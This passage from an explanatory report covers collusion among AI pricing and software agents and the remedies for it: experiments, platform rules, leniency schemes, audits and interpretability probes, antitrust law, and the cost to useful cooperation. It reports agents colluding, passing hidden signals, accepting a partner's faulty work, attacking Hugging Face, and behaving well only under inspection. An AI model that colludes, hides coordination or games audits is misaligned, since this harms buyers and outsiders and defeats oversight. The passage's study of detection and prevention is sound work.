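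Cahyono then removed the cause of the collusion by telling the agents that complete logs would now fit. In each pair, one agent's work was deliberately faulty, and its partner accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. This is the most encouraging result, although part of it may reflect limits that the agents already had. In a smaller test where complete logs still did not fit, colluding GPT-6-Luna agents accepted only 2 of 27 pieces of wrong work when the partner admitted it might be wrong. None of them lied to an auditor about whether the log had arrived. These agents had relaxed one unworkable rule but do not seem to have become dishonest in general.

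The study continued only pairs that had already colluded, which may make collusion look more persistent than it usually is. When the task was searching databases instead, a notice that rewards had stopped nearly ended collusion in GPT-6-Luna, with 1 collusive episode in 25. In a simulated market pilot, replacing a colluder broke up the coordination but made buyers worse off, because the new sellers opened above the monopoly price.

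Someone who finds agents colluding should first fix the task or rule and then delete the entire memory of every agent involved, because replacing only the worst offender is not enough.

### Changing the market or the platform

Foxabbott and colleagues propose changing the game itself, and report theoretical and experimental support for three ways of doing so. Their definition of collusion suggests two aims for such a change. It can remove the members' gain, so that there is no collusion, or make it profitable for a member to desert, so that strong collusion becomes weak and may break down.

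A shopping platform can make it profitable for a seller to undercut its coalition partner by steering buyers to the cheaper seller. Suppose both sellers in the market from Calvano and colleagues' study charge 1.78 and earn 0.32 each. A seller that cuts its price to 1.73 normally earns 0.34, a gain hardly worth starting a price war for. If the platform stops showing the more expensive seller, the seller that cuts its price earns 0.54.

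Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied two versions of this kind of rule, one that uses only current prices and a dynamic one that also uses past prices. With the price history, a platform could keep showing a seller to buyers for a while after it cuts its price, which would weaken a rival's retaliation. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* compares both versions with its own penalty. Sellers were trained under each rule and then tested in an ordinary market without it. The last column is calculated from the average prices using the market's demand formula.

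| Training | Average prices | Profit gain | Buyers' loss per potential buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.81 and 1.82 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Cheaper seller shown | 1.45 and 1.72 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Price history also counts | 1.52 and 1.57 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Penalty on retaliation | 1.47 and 1.47 | below 0.01 | almost 0 |

Both platform rules remove more than 90% of the profit gain but only about 80% of the buyers' loss, partly because one seller remains expensive. The comparison also understates the rules' effect, since a real platform would keep its rule in force. A more practical worry is that a platform that takes a percentage of each sale may earn more when prices are high. Hiding sellers also leaves buyers with less choice.

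An older method is to choose an auction format that makes collusion harder. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* cites Klemperer's argument that open ascending auctions help cartels, because bidders can signal to one another and immediately punish anyone who breaks the agreement. In a sealed-bid auction, a member can break the agreement and win before the others notice. Hiding information from competitors can also make collusion harder. When container shipping companies were publicly announcing future price increases, the European Commission did not fine them but made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions.

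New entrants can also break up coordination. Three French mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012. Each of the three then launched a low-cost brand. Adding a new software agent to a market is easy, but it helps only if the agent competes, and in Cahyono's experiment newcomers soon learned to collude.

### Leniency, reporting and audits

Competition authorities break up cartels by offering immunity to the first member that confesses. In 2016 the European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion, but MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

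*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* describes a version for pricing programs, which Banerjee proposed in 2023. The regulator guarantees an income to the first seller that cuts its price, but pays it only if the others retaliate. In the earlier example, the two shops each earn 18 per period at the monopoly price of 6. If one charges 5, it earns 35 once, then earns nothing in the lasting price war that follows. With a guarantee of 18 per period after retaliation, it earns more by cutting its price than by keeping it at 6, however long the game lasts. Its rival can see the same opportunity, so both should rush to cut first, and in theory the regulator never has to pay.

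That argument assumes that sellers understand the offer. A program that learns by trial and error would have to collect the guarantee several times before learning to expect it. Sellers might also take turns colluding and deserting to collect the money.

Operators could also reward agents for reporting others, which no agent did during the attack on Hugging Face. But without a penalty for false reports, an agent gains by reporting everybody. If a correct report adds 10 to its reward and a false one subtracts 30, it gains by reporting only when it is more than 75% sure. Somebody also has to verify the reports, which is difficult when the evidence is one model's interpretation of another's behaviour.

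Audits can detect collusion even if no agent reports it. The operator has to log messages, actions and changes to memory from the start, and should inspect some runs at random so that agents can't learn to behave well only when inspected. Asking another model to read the logs is not reliable enough, because some models miss collusion and others report it where the results show none, according to Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues in *Cooperative AI seminar*.

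Rose and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude, then combined the scores of all the agents in a group. On a blackjack task where agents passed hidden signals, the best method for each model ranked colluding runs above honest ones at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

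Choosing the best of several methods after seeing the results overstates how well the probes work, and they worked less well on agents that began colluding without instructions. An auditor also needs access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders. The approach is still worth pursuing, because in one of the test environments only 2 of 229 collusive episodes contained any mention of the coordination.

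If an audit leads to a ban on one agent, its developer can release a slightly altered copy, a problem that doesn't arise with human cartels. Sanctions are therefore more likely to work on the company that deploys the agent, because the company has an identity and money to lose.

### Why antitrust law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US federal law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. California's Cartwright Act does the same, as Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains. A high price is not illegal in itself. Courts can prohibit an agreement because it is a definite act, but a law against responding to competitors' prices would be hard to obey, since competitors watch one another's prices in any open market.

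Separate programs that learn to keep prices high make no agreement. Even where firms did agree, a plaintiff may struggle to plead a case. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) says that a federal complaint generally has to allege facts that rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently. Firms whose programs merely follow one another's prices can usually explain those prices as independent decisions.

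An amendment to California law, in effect since 1 January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*, the term covers any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data, whether public or private, to influence a price or commercial term. Lawmakers first planned to ban algorithms that rely on competitors' non-public data, but dropped the idea.

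The amendment also makes it illegal to coerce someone to adopt the price such an algorithm recommends. A complaint under California law now has to show only that a conspiracy is plausible and doesn't have to rule out independent action. Alston & Bird (2025) report that a companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million.

Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* argues that the ban probably reaches little new conduct, since it still requires conspiracy or coercion. That seems right about what the law prohibits, but its easier standard for complaints could matter more in practice. It lets more cases proceed far enough for plaintiffs to examine the software and the firms' records, where evidence of an agreement would be.

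New York went further, but only for housing. Under a law in force since 15 December 2025, a landlord enters an unlawful agreement by knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function" among landlords. Nobody has to prove that the landlords agreed. JD Supra's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting* adds that a landlord may break the law by basing a decision on the recommendation, even without adopting it, and that the law covers old data as well as current data. Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) called it the first state law of its kind and said it was unclear whether and how the state's new pricing rules would be enforced.

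| How prices rise | US federal law | California | New York, for rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms agree, and software carries out the agreement | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Competitors follow one supplier's recommendations | Illegal if plaintiffs prove an unlawful agreement | The same, but easier to plead; coercion is also illegal | Illegal if the software coordinates landlords and they know or recklessly ignore it |
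| Each firm's own program learns to keep prices high | Probably legal | Probably legal | Probably legal |

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Concerted practices include looser contact, such as competitors exchanging their plans, so the prohibition could make cases about shared software easier. But firms are still allowed to adapt independently to what their rivals do, so separate programs that learn to keep prices high would probably not be prohibited under EU law either.

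Language-model agents that agree on a price floor by email leave better evidence of collusion than programs that never communicate. A court would still have to decide whether a deal between two programs counts as a deal between their owners, who may have asked only for higher profit. US agencies have taken a firm position on older software. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) cites a 2024 statement by the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice that hotels cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust law.

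Jain and Kiran want firms to disclose the prompts they give to pricing agents and to test different wordings in simulation before using them. In their experiment, two Gemini agents divided a market between them after two rounds when the prompt stressed efficiency. When the prompt stressed beating the competitor, the agents had only partly specialised after five rounds. This is one small experiment, and some specialisation may be efficient, but the result supports testing the prompt along with the model.

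*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) argues that firms can collude through their choice of learning program, so authorities should regulate that choice by constraining settings such as how much a program experiments. This would cover the separate programs that current law probably misses. But regulators would have to keep up with the software, and a limit written for trial-and-error learners would barely apply to a language model.

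### Suppressing useful cooperation

Most of these measures make it harder for agents to work together for any purpose. Agents that can't share memory or send free-form messages will also be worse at writing software as a team. Developers train agents to coordinate on large tasks, and *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is hard to do this without also teaching them to coordinate on harmful tasks, which call for much the same skills.

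In the post's example, an untrusted agent tries to hack a data centre, a monitoring agent tells a human, and the human shuts the untrusted agent down. Under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, the monitor and the human could count as colluding against the hacker if both gain from it. A rule against all coordination at another's expense would therefore ban the reporting that protects outsiders.

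One commenter proposes counting only secret agreements as collusion. This rule would clear a monitor that openly reports to a human, but it would also have excused much of what the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, because METR found that they rarely tried to hide from humans.

Blocking communication or punishing every joint action can also deter harmless cooperation. A penalty for the outsider's loss has this problem much less, because agents that write software together and harm nobody receive no penalty. It can still deter too much if it counts only losses. For example, a penalty for a rival's lost customers might stop two firms from developing a better product. Counting the buyers' gain as well would let the product go ahead, but the agents' developer would then have to estimate the effect on everyone, which is harder than estimating a single loss.
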